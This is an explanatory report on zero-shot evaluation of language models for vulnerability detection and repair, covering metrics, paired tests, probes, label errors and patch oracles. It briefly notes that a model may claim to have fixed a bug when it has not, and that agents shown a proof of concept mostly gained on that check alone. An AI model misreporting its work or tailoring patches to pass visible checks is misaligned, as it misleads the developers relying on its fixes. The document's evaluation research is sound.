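# Evaluating frontier language models on security-engineering tasks without task-specific fine-tuning

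## How a zero-shot security evaluation works

A zero-shot security evaluation measures how well a general-purpose language model performs a security task it was not specifically trained for. The evaluator gives the model some code and an instruction, then checks its answer. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 learned from very large collections of text and code, and people use them for tasks ranging from writing letters to programming. If such a model can also find security flaws, software teams and attackers can both use it to examine code that nobody has time to read.

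Researchers test models on four kinds of tasks. In detection, the model decides whether code contains a flaw. In repair, it rewrites flawed code to remove the flaw. In secure code generation, it writes new code from a description, and the evaluator checks that the code is both functional and safe. In maintenance, it updates security tests that have stopped working because a software library they call has changed.

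### Flaws, catalogues and fixes

The CVE Program keeps the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, reproduces the program's definition: a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, "results in a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". This means someone can use the flaw to read data, alter data or stop the system from working. Each entry, also called a CVE, has its own identifier and points to specific versions of the code, so two parties can be certain they mean the same flaw.

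A CWE is a category of weakness. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* from MITRE, which maintains the CWE list, a weakness is an underlying condition that can appear in many products, while a vulnerability is a specific instance in one product. One CWE can therefore underlie many CVEs. For example, CVE-2022-4450 is a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL in which the code releases the same memory twice, a mistake categorised as CWE-415, or "double free". Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on this CVE in *Exploring the Limits of ChatGPT in Software Security Applications*. ChatGPT missed the double free and offered general advice about sanity checks.

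A patch is a change that corrects a problem in software, and it is often the only complete remedy for a security flaw, as NIST's *patch management* (2016) notes. Evaluators also use patches to get two nearly identical code samples, one with the flaw (before the patch) and one without it (after the patch). A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or small program that shows a vulnerability is present. If the PoC crashes the old version and has no effect on the new one, that is good evidence that the patch fixed the flaw, at least along the code path the PoC takes.

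### What "zero-shot" means

The usual definitions of zero-shot prompting and its alternatives come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. It orders four settings by how much task-specific data each needs. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 was given as many as would fit, which was 10 to 100. One-shot prompting gives a single example, and zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction in ordinary language.

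Examples in the prompt can raise a score without teaching the model any new facts. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The examples may help partly by showing the expected answer format. The GPT-3 paper calls the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not know the format without seeing an example. The same problem arises in security tests, where a model can answer a yes-or-no question with a page of advice.

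An agent harness changes something else. It is software that lets a model run commands, edit files and try again over many steps, and it can do this with or without solved examples in the prompt. So an agent can be zero-shot too, strictly speaking. In security papers, though, a zero-shot score usually means one prompt and no tools, and agent results need separate treatment. (The similar phrase "evaluation harness" means the infrastructure that runs a whole test from end to end, in the vocabulary that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out for its engineers.)

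Some papers use "zero-shot" loosely. A footnote in the GPT-3 paper points out that the label "zero-shot transfer" was often applied to methods that put demonstrations in the prompt. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) applied the word to FLAN, a model fine-tuned on many tasks written as instructions and then tested on types of task left out of that training. Others are stricter than the definition requires. In *From Large to Mammoth*, a comparison of 21 models as vulnerability detectors, Lin and Mohaisen also withheld CVE and CWE descriptions, so each model had only the code to work from.

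None of these uses of "zero-shot" implies that a model has never seen similar code. The term entered this field with Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*. The models in that study had already been trained mostly on code, as da Silva and Westphall (2024) point out in *A Survey of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity*. A model may even have been trained on the task itself. *Task Contamination* (2023) found evidence that some language models had seen examples of supposedly new tasks during their general training. On classification tasks where this could not have happened, the models rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. Those were general language tasks and older models, so the result does not transfer directly to security. But vulnerable open-source code and its official patch are both on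 the public web, where much training data comes from. "Not fine-tuned for this task" describes what the evaluator did and gives little information about how the developer trained the model earlier.

### One item through the pipeline

Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides any test into three parts: a dataset of samples with expected answers, a "solver" that produces an answer for each sample, and a "scorer" that grades it. The solver can be a single model call or a full agent. For example, in the detection study *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested 68 models on pairs of functions, each made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version.

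Each test item is a single function. The evaluation software inserts the function's text into a fixed template and sends it to the model with the same instruction every other model gets. Under that instruction, the model must begin with a line that states "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" in a set form, then give a short justification. The prompt contains no solved examples. The model answers three times, at a setting that lets the wording and the verdict vary between attempts.

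Next, a small program parses each answer, here by looking for the verdict line. A model that reasons at length can run out of room before it gives a verdict. When Cichoń and Dmitruk capped answers at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave no verdict line in 19.3% of its samples. The share fell to 0.6% at 4,096 tokens and to zero at 32,768, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash still hit the 32,768-token limit in 10% of its samples. Counting a missing verdict as "not vulnerable" would make the score depend on the cap as well as the model. Cichoń and Dmitruk recorded missing verdicts as a separate outcome and took the majority of the three attempts as the model's answer.

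Some evaluators have a second language model read the answer and extract the verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk tried three such judges on the same outputs. They measured pair-correct, the share of pairs in which a model flags the vulnerable version and clears the patched one. The median change across models was 0.001, but some models changed much more. One modified open model wrote "vulnerable" for both versions in 99% of pairs, and its pair-correct rose from 0.006 to between 0.16 and 0.18 when a judge read its full analysis. When an answer had no verdict line, the judges almost always returned a verdict anyway, split nearly evenly between vulnerable and not vulnerable.

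After parsing, a check called the oracle determines whether the answer is correct. In this study, the oracle compares the answer with a label that marks the function before the fix as vulnerable and the function after it as safe. This comparison is easy to run, but it gives full credit to a model that flags the right function for the wrong reason. *ChainVul* (2026) traces the problem to older benchmarks' assumption that the tools being tested have fixed detection rules and seldom report arbitrary issues, whereas a language model can always find something to criticise. *ChainVul* therefore records the root cause of each vulnerability and checks whether the model identified it. Wu and colleagues did a version of this by hand in 2023, crediting ChatGPT only if the flaws it named included the real one.

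For repair, the oracle usually runs the code. The evaluator applies the model's patch, reruns the PoC, and runs the existing test suite to check whether the patch broke anything else. Some studies also run a developer's test, which the maintainers wrote alongside their own fix. These checks are needed because a model may say it has fixed a bug when it hasn't. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

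The last step is to add up the results, preferably over several runs, because a model's score can vary even when the tasks stay the same. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested each model on four plugins with five different prompts, for a total of 20 trials, and ran the full set three times. Claude Opus 4.6 found the vulnerability in 55% of trials in the first run, 70% in the second and 65% in the third. If the paper had reported only one run, the score could have been any of these three. With 20 trials per run, each success changes the score by five percentage points.

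### Precision, recall and the other rates

Detection results reduce to four counts. Wu and colleagues took 34 real CVEs and gave GPT-4 the vulnerable code and the officially fixed code for each, 68 samples in all. Their published figures imply this table:

| | GPT-4 flagged it | GPT-4 did not |
|---|---|---|
| 34 vulnerable samples | 17 true positives (TP) | 17 false negatives (FN) |
| 34 fixed samples | 6 false positives (FP) | 28 true negatives (TN) |

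Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flags that were right, here 17/23, or 74%. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of real flaws that the model caught, here 17/34, or 50%. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of safe samples that the model wrongly flagged, here 6/34, or about 18%. F1, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 34/57, or 0.60.

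An F1 of 0.60 is easy to overrate. On a set that is half vulnerable and half safe, with an oracle that checks only the yes-or-no answer, a rule that flags everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. Wu and colleagues' oracle was stricter, since GPT-4 also had to name the right flaw. Precision also depends on how common flaws are in the test set, and half is far more than in most real code. Suppose that 10 functions in 1,000 are vulnerable and that GPT-4 keeps the same recall and false positive rate. It would catch 5 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 175 of the other 990, so its precision would fall from 74% to under 3%.

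It also helps to check which rate a summary quotes. Wu and colleagues write in their introduction that detection accuracy drops from 98% on short synthetic programs to 66% on real software. Their counts show that 98% is GPT-4's recall on the synthetic set, while 66% is the share of all real samples it got right. The share of correct answers fell from 92% to 66%, and recall fell from 98% to 50%, which is a much worse drop for anyone who wants to find flaws. Missing answers can also inflate a rate. GPT-3.5 failed to give a usable answer on 8 of the 68 real samples. Its published recall of 17.24% is 5 out of 29, which leaves out five vulnerable samples. Counting them as misses gives 5 out of 34, or 15%.

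### From code completion to chatbots

Before ChatGPT existed, Pearce and colleagues studied whether tools built to complete a programmer's code could also repair it. They tested seven models: three versions of OpenAI's Codex, two of AI21's Jurassic-1, the open-source PolyCoder, and a small model they had trained themselves. A completion model only continues the text it receives, so much of the work went into writing prompts that repaired code would naturally follow, and the same information could be phrased in many ways. A patch counted as a repair only if it stopped the proof-of-concept exploit from working and the program still passed its regression tests.

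By that standard, the models repaired all 7 of the hand-written cases and 8 of 12 real vulnerabilities from open-source projects. A case counted as repaired if any model produced a passing patch in any of its attempts, so no single model would have done as well in a single try. Pearce and colleagues also read the patches for the real cases and judged many of the passing ones unreasonable. One of the fixes was in the training data. Pearce and colleagues established the approach and encountered most of the problems that later evaluators had to deal with.

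ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made this kind of test much easier to set up because an evaluator could ask the model to do a task in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues' repair prompt was "Can you fix the vulnerabilities in the following code?" GPT-4 repaired 139 of 154 synthetic cases (90%, although the paper's introduction gives 95%) and GPT-3.5 repaired 119. GPT-4 also repaired three or four of 12 recent CVEs in OpenSSL (the paper's table and text disagree). Wu and colleagues also used it to fix ordinary bugs, turn machine-level code back into C, and adapt an official patch to an older version of a medical-records program. The range of tasks was new, but patch adaptation and root-cause analysis were each tested on only one known vulnerability. That shows a model can do a task once but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed.

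Other groups worked at larger scale. Lin and Mohaisen describe a study by Liu and colleagues that tested ChatGPT alongside 11 existing methods on six vulnerability-management tasks, using 70,346 samples. ChatGPT did well at summarising bug reports but had more trouble with complex tasks. Lin and Mohaisen also describe SecLLMHolmes, in which Ullah and colleagues gave eight models 228 code scenarios, found that answers changed from run to run, and concluded that the models of the time were unreliable detectors. In repair research, *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) treats Pearce and colleagues' work as the baseline and describes a shift from "one-shot" patches (meaning one attempt, not one example) to systems that feed test results back to the model so it can revise its patch.

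GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Both are newer than the models in these early studies but are now old. As of December 2026, OpenAI's strongest public model is GPT-6.2 Astra. DeepSeek has followed V3 with V3.2 and then the V4 series, and Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests in September 2026 included models from both. Security studies take months to run and publish, so GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 still appear in many results tables.

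## Telling vulnerable code from patched code

A rule that flags every function as vulnerable can get a higher F1 score than GPT-4 did on real CVEs. A paired test prevents this by showing the model the vulnerable function and its fixed version separately and giving credit only if it classifies both correctly. A rule that gives every function the same label therefore scores zero.

### The paired test

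Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, introduced this way of scoring together with PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions from 755 software projects. They matched vulnerable functions with their patched versions and kept only pairs that share at least 80% of their text, which left 5,480 pairs. Each pair has one of four outcomes:

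| | Patched version flagged | Patched version cleared |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable version flagged** | both flagged | correct |
| **Vulnerable version cleared** | reversed | both cleared |

Labelling single functions is easier than telling vulnerable code from patched code because a detector can use clues unrelated to the flaw. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts alone. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on Big-Vul, a dataset of single functions, where the best published detector had 0.96. On another dataset, DiverseVul, it reached only 0.11, compared with 0.48. Such clues are less useful for comparing the two versions of a patched function, which have nearly the same words. The fix may change only a buffer size or add one check.

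Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even easier to inflate. PrimeVul's full test set has 695 vulnerable functions among 25,911, so a detector that labels every function as not vulnerable is 97.3% accurate.

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested eight models on SecLLMHolmes, a set of 228 scenarios. All eight often flagged code that a patch had already fixed. The set consists of 48 hand-written programs, 30 samples from real projects (15 CVEs, before and after the fix) and 150 programs with altered names, spacing or library calls. Ullah and colleagues tried 17 prompting techniques, ranging from a bare question to a security-expert role with worked examples.

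One of the hand-written programs reserves four characters of space for each character of input, but one of its encodings needs five. A chat version of Google's PaLM 2 flagged this program as vulnerable in all ten runs under each of four zero-shot prompts, but it also flagged the fixed version every time. With the plain question, GPT-4 reported no vulnerability in either version in all ten runs. When the prompt also called GPT-4 a "helpful assistant", it flagged the vulnerable version in six of ten runs. Changing names or library functions in the altered programs also led to wrong answers, in up to 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4.

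PrimeVul's pairs gave similar results on a larger scale. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 labeled both versions correctly in 12.9% of pairs, both as vulnerable in 54.3%, both as safe in 24.5%, and each incorrectly in 8.3%. GPT-3.5 instead labeled both versions as safe in 83.5% of pairs. Random guessing got 22.7% of pairs right, and Ding and colleagues concluded that the models did no better than chance.

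PrimeVul's pairs are still in use. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (September 2026) used them as the common benchmark for several detection systems. Protocols differ, though, and in *TREAT* (2025) the model sees both versions together and returns two labels. Because the model can compare the versions directly, its scores should not be grouped with scores from protocols that use a separate prompt for each version.

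### A rule that ignores the code

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models. They accessed seven through the developers' or hosts' interfaces: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, two DeepSeek models (R1 and V3.2) and two Qwen models (Qwen3-Coder and the small Qwen3-8B). They tested these seven on six benchmarks, using 200 pairs each from PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul and JitVul, 33 pairs from SecLLMHolmes, and 1,000 pairs drawn from a set they had pooled from three sources. They tested the other 61, all open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, only on those 1,000 pairs. None of the 68 is among the strongest models of December 2026.

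Cichoń and Dmitruk compared each model with a null model to find out how much of a score requires no reading of the code. The null model flags any function with a fixed probability *p*, whether it is vulnerable or patched. It flags both versions of a pair with probability *p*² and clears both with probability (1 − *p*)². It gets a pair right, flagging the vulnerable version and clearing the patched one, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and it reverses a pair with the same probability. Its net score, the correct rate minus the reversed rate, is therefore zero for every *p*.

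The null model's F1 is another matter. Over *n* pairs it produces *np* true positives, *np* false positives and *n*(1 − *p*) false negatives, so

F1 = 2*np* / (2*np* + *np* + *n*(1 − *p*)) = 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*).

F1 rises from 0 to 0.67 as *p*, the probability that the rule flags a piece of code as vulnerable, goes from 0 to 1. Pair-correct peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half and falls to zero at either end. Moving from a coin toss to flagging everything therefore raises F1 from 0.50 to 0.67 but lowers pair-correct from 0.25 to 0.

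The seven models did as follows on the pooled draw:

| | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.254 | 0.530 | 0.179 | 0.037 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 0.533 | 0.271 | 0.019 | 0.158 | 0.628 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.173 | 0.670 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.126 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.207 | 0.443 | 0.237 | 0.112 | 0.095 | 0.590 |
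| GPT-5.2 | 0.111 | 0.819 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.092 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.102 | 0.411 | 0.453 | 0.034 | 0.068 | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.082 | 0.674 | 0.188 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.608 |
| *Flag everything* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| *Toss a coin* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.500 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table. Out of 1,000 pairs, it flagged both versions in 819, only the vulnerable version in 111, only the patched version in 19, and neither in 51. It therefore flagged 930 of the vulnerable functions (93%) and 838 of the patched ones (84%). Its F1 is 1,860 / (1,860 + 838 + 70), or 0.672, almost the same as the score for flagging every function.

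Even GPT-5.2's pair-correct score of 0.111 is close to the 0.103 that the null model would get at the same overall flag rate of 88%. But GPT-5.2 reversed only 19 pairs, while the null model would reverse about 103, as many as it would get right. GPT-5.2 gave the two versions different answers in 130 pairs and was right in 85% of those. By the same calculation, Opus 4.8 was right in 90% of the pairs where its answers differed. Both models fail mainly because they rarely change their answer when the code is patched.

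DeepSeek R1 and the newer V3.2 each flagged both versions in about 67% of pairs, but R1 did much better on the rest. R1 flagged 84% of vulnerable functions and 72% of patched ones, while V3.2 flagged 76% and 73%. The gap between a model's two percentages is its net score, since pairs with both versions flagged add equally to both and cancel out. V3.2's gap is under three points. On PrimeVul's own pairs, its net score was slightly negative because it flagged only the patched version more often than only the vulnerable one. Yet its F1 on the pooled draw was 0.608, not far below R1's 0.661.

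The pattern holds across all 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Cichoń and Dmitruk ranked the combinations by F1 and by the share of pairs with both versions flagged, and the two rankings had a correlation of +0.86. The correlation between F1 and pair-correct was +0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to +0.46, so there may be no relationship. On all six benchmarks, the model with the best F1 was different from the model with the best pair-correct. Results that Cichoń and Dmitruk collected from other papers include a more extreme case, in which GPT-4o with a plain prompt had an F1 of 66% on JitVul but got 1% of pairs right.

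The null model also changes how to read Ding and colleagues' comparison with random guessing. Flipping a coin gets 25% of pairs right, more than 65 of the 68 models, but only because it flags half of all functions. GPT-4's step-by-step answers on PrimeVul amounted to flagging 67% of vulnerable functions and 63% of patched ones. Its net score was just under five points, against zero for the coin, so it was a poor detector but not worse than random.

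For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval around the net score includes zero. Random flagging doesn't explain this result, because 64 of the 68 models gave both versions of a pair the same answer more often than independent answers would produce, and three of the other four flagged practically every function. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdict depends on the text the two versions share. A model may flag a function that copies outside input into memory whether or not the function includes the check that makes it safe.

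Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, reached a compatible view by reading a model's answers. In a preliminary experiment, DeepSeek's chat model judged 10 of 30 PrimeVul pairs correctly. Its individual statements about the code were nearly always true, and its errors were omissions and misjudgments. In a separate exercise on short Python programs, Liu and Gao checked 337 of the model's claims about program structure and found none wrong. The model seems to read code well enough but judge its security poorly, though 30 pairs and one model are limited evidence.

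Paired scores are also a poor way to rank models. By pair-correct, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B beat Opus 4.8 on four of the six benchmarks. It also led on the pooled draw, but that lead disappears when reversed pairs count against a model, because Qwen3-8B reversed 112 pairs and Opus 4.8 reversed 19. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared models ranked next to each other by pair-correct, and the data could separate the two models in only 3 of 36 comparisons.

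A stricter oracle, which checks a model's explanation as well as its verdict, makes the evaluation more informative. In cited results from the OpenVul benchmark, where a judge checked both, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 22.5% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 7.5%. The small models probably reach some of their correct verdicts for the wrong reasons.

### What a probe finds inside the models

The patch might fail to change the verdict because it barely affects the model's internal processing, or because it affects the processing but not the answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk investigated this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, using learned weights. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Cichoń and Dmitruk averaged each model's activations over a function, trained the probe on labelled examples, and tested it on projects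 outside the training data. The probe got a pair right if it scored the vulnerable version higher than the patched one.

In six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the probe ranked 81% to 82% of pairs correctly. The models' written verdicts ranked 50% to 57% correctly, counting each tie as half correct. Using the probability of "yes" instead of the written answer did not help, with 45% to 55% ranked correctly.

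Length could explain these figures, because patches usually add code. The patched version is longer in 87.5% of pairs, so a rule that calls the shorter version vulnerable beats the probe. To control for this, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked at 564 pairs whose versions differ in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe still ranked 78% of these correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. On the 125 pairs where the patch removed code, the median probe fell to 55%, close to chance. The probe seems to have learned to recognize added protective code.

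The difference between the two versions therefore reaches the activations, so the low verdict scores cannot be due to a lack of usable clues in the text. This does not show that the models can identify the vulnerable version but fail to report it, because Cichoń and Dmitruk trained the probe on the right answers and had it rank two versions, which is easier than judging one function alone. They also did not test whether the models use this information, which would require altering the activations along the direction the probe found and checking whether the verdicts changed.

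The probe did about equally well on all 67 models, between 76% and 83%, although their verdicts differed widely. Because the signal is about as strong in bad detectors as in good ones, it may reflect how people write patches more than what any model understands. The result does not cover closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8, because outside researchers cannot access their activations.

### Alarms when flaws are rare

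When only 1 function in 100 is vulnerable, GPT-4's precision on real CVEs falls below 3%, and the same sum comes out worse for Opus 4.8. On the pooled draw, Opus 4.8 flagged 71% of vulnerable functions and 55% of patched ones. Suppose that it kept those rates on 10,000 functions of which 100 were vulnerable:

| | Functions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 100 | 71 |
| Safe | 9,900 | about 5,465 |

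Of roughly 5,536 alarms, 71 (1.3%) would be right. The developer would have to check about 78 functions for each real flaw found and would still miss 29 flaws.

This is a pessimistic case, because most safe code is not nearly identical to a vulnerable function. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, CodeT5, and their results imply that it flagged 14% of patched versions of vulnerable functions but only about 1% of all the benign functions in the test set. If Opus 4.8's false-alarm rate fell by the same factor on ordinary code, it would be about 4%, and around 15% of the model's alarms would be correct. This is only an illustration, since CodeT5 is a different kind of detector and Cichoń and Dmitruk tested Opus 4.8 only on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions.

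At these odds, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.7% for half the alarms to be right. Ding and colleagues set a similar limit in their Vulnerability Detection Score, which is the share of flaws a detector misses when its false positive rate is held at or below 0.5%. The score suits detectors that output a number, because the evaluator can move the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. A chat model that answers yes or no has no such threshold. Rewording the prompt can change how often the model flags code, as happened with GPT-4 in SecLLMHolmes, but it gives the evaluator only crude control.

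### Wrong labels

All these calculations depend on the labels being right. In most datasets, the labels come from commits, the recorded changes to a project's code. If a commit fixes a vulnerability, the dataset's builders label every function it changed as vulnerable before the commit and safe after it. But a commit often includes other changes. To fix an overflow, a programmer may add a size parameter to one function and then have to update every function that calls it. The builders then label the old versions of all those callers as vulnerable.

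Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, checked 70 functions labelled vulnerable in each of four datasets. The label was wrong for 20% of the functions from Devign, 46% from Big-Vul and 71% from D2A. They found no errors in Juliet, a dataset of programs written to contain known flaws. D2A did worst because its labels came from a static analyser's warnings, most of which were false. With samples this small, each figure could be off by about ten points. They did not check the "safe" labels, since nobody can prove that a function has no flaw.

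Later audits found more errors in Devign's "vulnerable" labels. Croft and colleagues found 80% of them correct, Risse and colleagues found 47%, and Ding and colleagues found 24%. These figures differ partly because the audits used different criteria. Croft and colleagues could accept a function that called the flawed one, while Risse and colleagues accepted only the function where the flaw originated. Even the highest figure means that one label in five is wrong. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, report that studies at prominent software engineering conferences have used datasets with doubtful labels and many duplicates.

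Duplicates mostly inflate the scores of detectors trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. Wrong labels also affect zero-shot models. If a function labeled vulnerable never was, its versions before and after the patch are both safe, and a model that correctly classifies both as safe is marked wrong on the pair.

PrimeVul is stricter, labeling a function vulnerable only if it is the only function that a security commit changed, or if the official CVE description names the function or its file. Ding and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that 86% of labels under the first rule and 92% under the second were correct. A perfect detector would therefore get roughly one PrimeVul pair in ten wrong. Label errors are far too rare to explain why the seven models got only 7% to 18% of pairs right.

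### Functions without their callers

A more serious objection is that a function's text alone may not be enough to determine whether it is vulnerable. One function in the machine-learning library TensorFlow divides by a number supplied by its caller. The program crashes if that number is zero, so the function has a CVE. The same function would be safe if every caller made sure the number was never zero.

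Risse and colleagues measured how often a function's own code is not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. Two of them spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, Devign and DiverseVul, and judged that 151 really were. In all 151, a reader needed information from outside the function to be sure, usually about the functions it calls or the values it receives. They also examined 90 functions labelled safe, and for 82 of them could imagine a program in which the function would be vulnerable. Yet 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed from leading venues defined detection as a yes-or-no question about a single function.

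Ding and colleagues concede that such a test "may be asking an impossible question". Flagging both versions can even be sensible for a model that has to say yes or no, because the patch deals with one danger and the function may still depend on its callers for protection from others. Nobody knows how well people would do on these pairs, since Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure human accuracy. A pair-correct score of 0.18 should therefore not be read as 18% of what is achievable.

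The objection is a weaker defense of F1. If a function's text is not enough to determine whether it is vulnerable, a high F1 on such functions must come from something other than finding the flaw, and the null model shows how much a high flag rate alone can raise F1. Whatever the cause of a small net score, a developer can learn little from the verdict about whether the fix is in place.

Risse and colleagues suggest changing the task by letting a detector abstain, giving it the whole repository, or asking it to produce a test that demonstrates the flaw. Cichoń and Dmitruk would keep using pairs, but only those that a reader can classify from the function's text.

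The models of 2023 did badly on real-world code even with extra context. Ullah and colleagues shortened the files to fit the prompt but kept the functions that call the vulnerable one or that it calls. Newer systems have done better with more elaborate methods. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite one by Wang and Huang, in which several agents first write down how the code is supposed to behave, that got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right. Outside such benchmarks, *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, finds that AI systems now discover and confirm real vulnerabilities at expert level, so scores on isolated functions don't set an upper limit on what models can do with a whole program.

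## Repairing vulnerabilities and deciding whether a patch is correct

An evaluator checks a detector's verdict against a label, which may be wrong. A patch offers better evidence because the evaluator can run the patched program, but a run only shows how the program handles the inputs tested. A patch can stop one crash without fixing the underlying flaw, or fix the flaw but break a feature.

Comparing a patch with the official fix avoids running any code, but it works badly because many bugs have more than one good fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an exact-match rule would have rejected 45 of 177 correct patches because they differed from the developers' code. Some of the 45 changed a different part of the program.

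### The ladder of oracles

An evaluator who does run the program can apply up to four checks. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, apply them in this order:

| Check | What a pass means |
|---|---|
| Build | The program still compiles |
| PoC | The input known to cause the crash no longer does |
| Old tests | The tests that existed before the fix still pass |
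| Developer's test | The program does what its maintainers intended on inputs close to the bug |

Compiling is weak evidence that a patch is secure. Of 319 model-written Java patches in *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 86.8% compiled, but only 24.8% removed the flaw and kept the program working. Another 10.3% passed every functional test but were still exploitable, so a team that relied on its ordinary tests would have accepted them.

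The existing tests are a weak check for a similar reason. They passed while the flaw was there, so a patch that changes nothing would normally pass them too. They can show that a patch broke a feature, but only if that feature already had a test.

Rerunning the PoC is the first check that tests for the flaw itself, but a patch can pass by blocking only the route that the PoC takes. Three of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, including SEC-bench, stop at this check.

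Le and colleagues took their developer's tests from the official fixes. Patches that pass the developer's test almost always pass the PoC as well, with one exception among 734 results in their experiments.

### Two patches for one PHP bug

PHP's range() function returns a list of values between two endpoints. One version of PHP crashed when the endpoints were a number and an empty array. To check whether both endpoints were strings, the code added up the numeric codes PHP uses for their types. The sum for a number and an array was high enough to pass this check, so PHP tried to read a non-string value as a string.

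PHP's maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. Le and colleagues compare this with a more defensive patch, which adds a check just before PHP reads the strings and raises an error unless both endpoints are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, so the first three checks don't distinguish them.

The two patches behave differently when one endpoint is a number and the other is a string that contains a digit, such as 9.9 and "0". PHP should convert the string to a number and return a numeric range. The maintainers' patch does this, while the defensive patch raises an error. The developer's test calls range() with these values and compares the result with the expected list, so only the maintainers' patch passes. The defensive patch would stop the crash but break any program that relied on the conversion.

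### Three experiments on 112 bugs

Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs (25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust) from 84 open-source projects to see how much the set-up of a test affects the score. They kept a bug only if the official fix passed all four checks. The models worked as agents in a harness called OpenCode, so the scores are not comparable with scores from a single prompt. Le and colleagues ran each condition once.

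The first experiment varied whether the prompt explained how to build and test the project. With Claude Sonnet 4.0, the instructions raised the PoC pass rate for C and C++ from 72% to 92%, or five more of the 25 bugs. The rate for Rust rose from 80% to 84%, and the rate for Go fell slightly, from 72.6% to 69.4%. The agent could work out how to build and test Go and Rust projects without instructions because those languages have standard commands. C and C++ procedures differ between projects, and an agent that can't build the project can't check its work. The developer-test pass rate for C and C++ rose only from 28% to 36%, or two more bugs.

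The second experiment varied whether the agent could see the PoC. The Go PoCs were short programs that a person could read. Showing them to the agent raised the share of patches that stopped the PoC from 69.4% to 95.2%, an increase of 16 patches. The share that passed the developer's test rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%, an increase of four. Much of the gain was therefore in passing the check that the agent had been shown.

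For C and C++, the PoC was an input file, usually binary data, and showing it to the agent changed neither the PoC rate (92%) nor the developer-test rate (36%). Le and colleagues explain that a binary file, unlike a readable program, doesn't show which function is at fault or how it should behave. The C and C++ bug reports also already included a trace of the crash. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the language changed along with the form of the PoC. The agent had also failed the PoC check on only two of the 25 C and C++ bugs without seeing the PoC, so it had little room to improve on that check.

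The third experiment kept the build instructions, withheld the PoC and changed the model:

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed the old tests | Passed the developer's test | Stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 patches |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 patches |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 patches |

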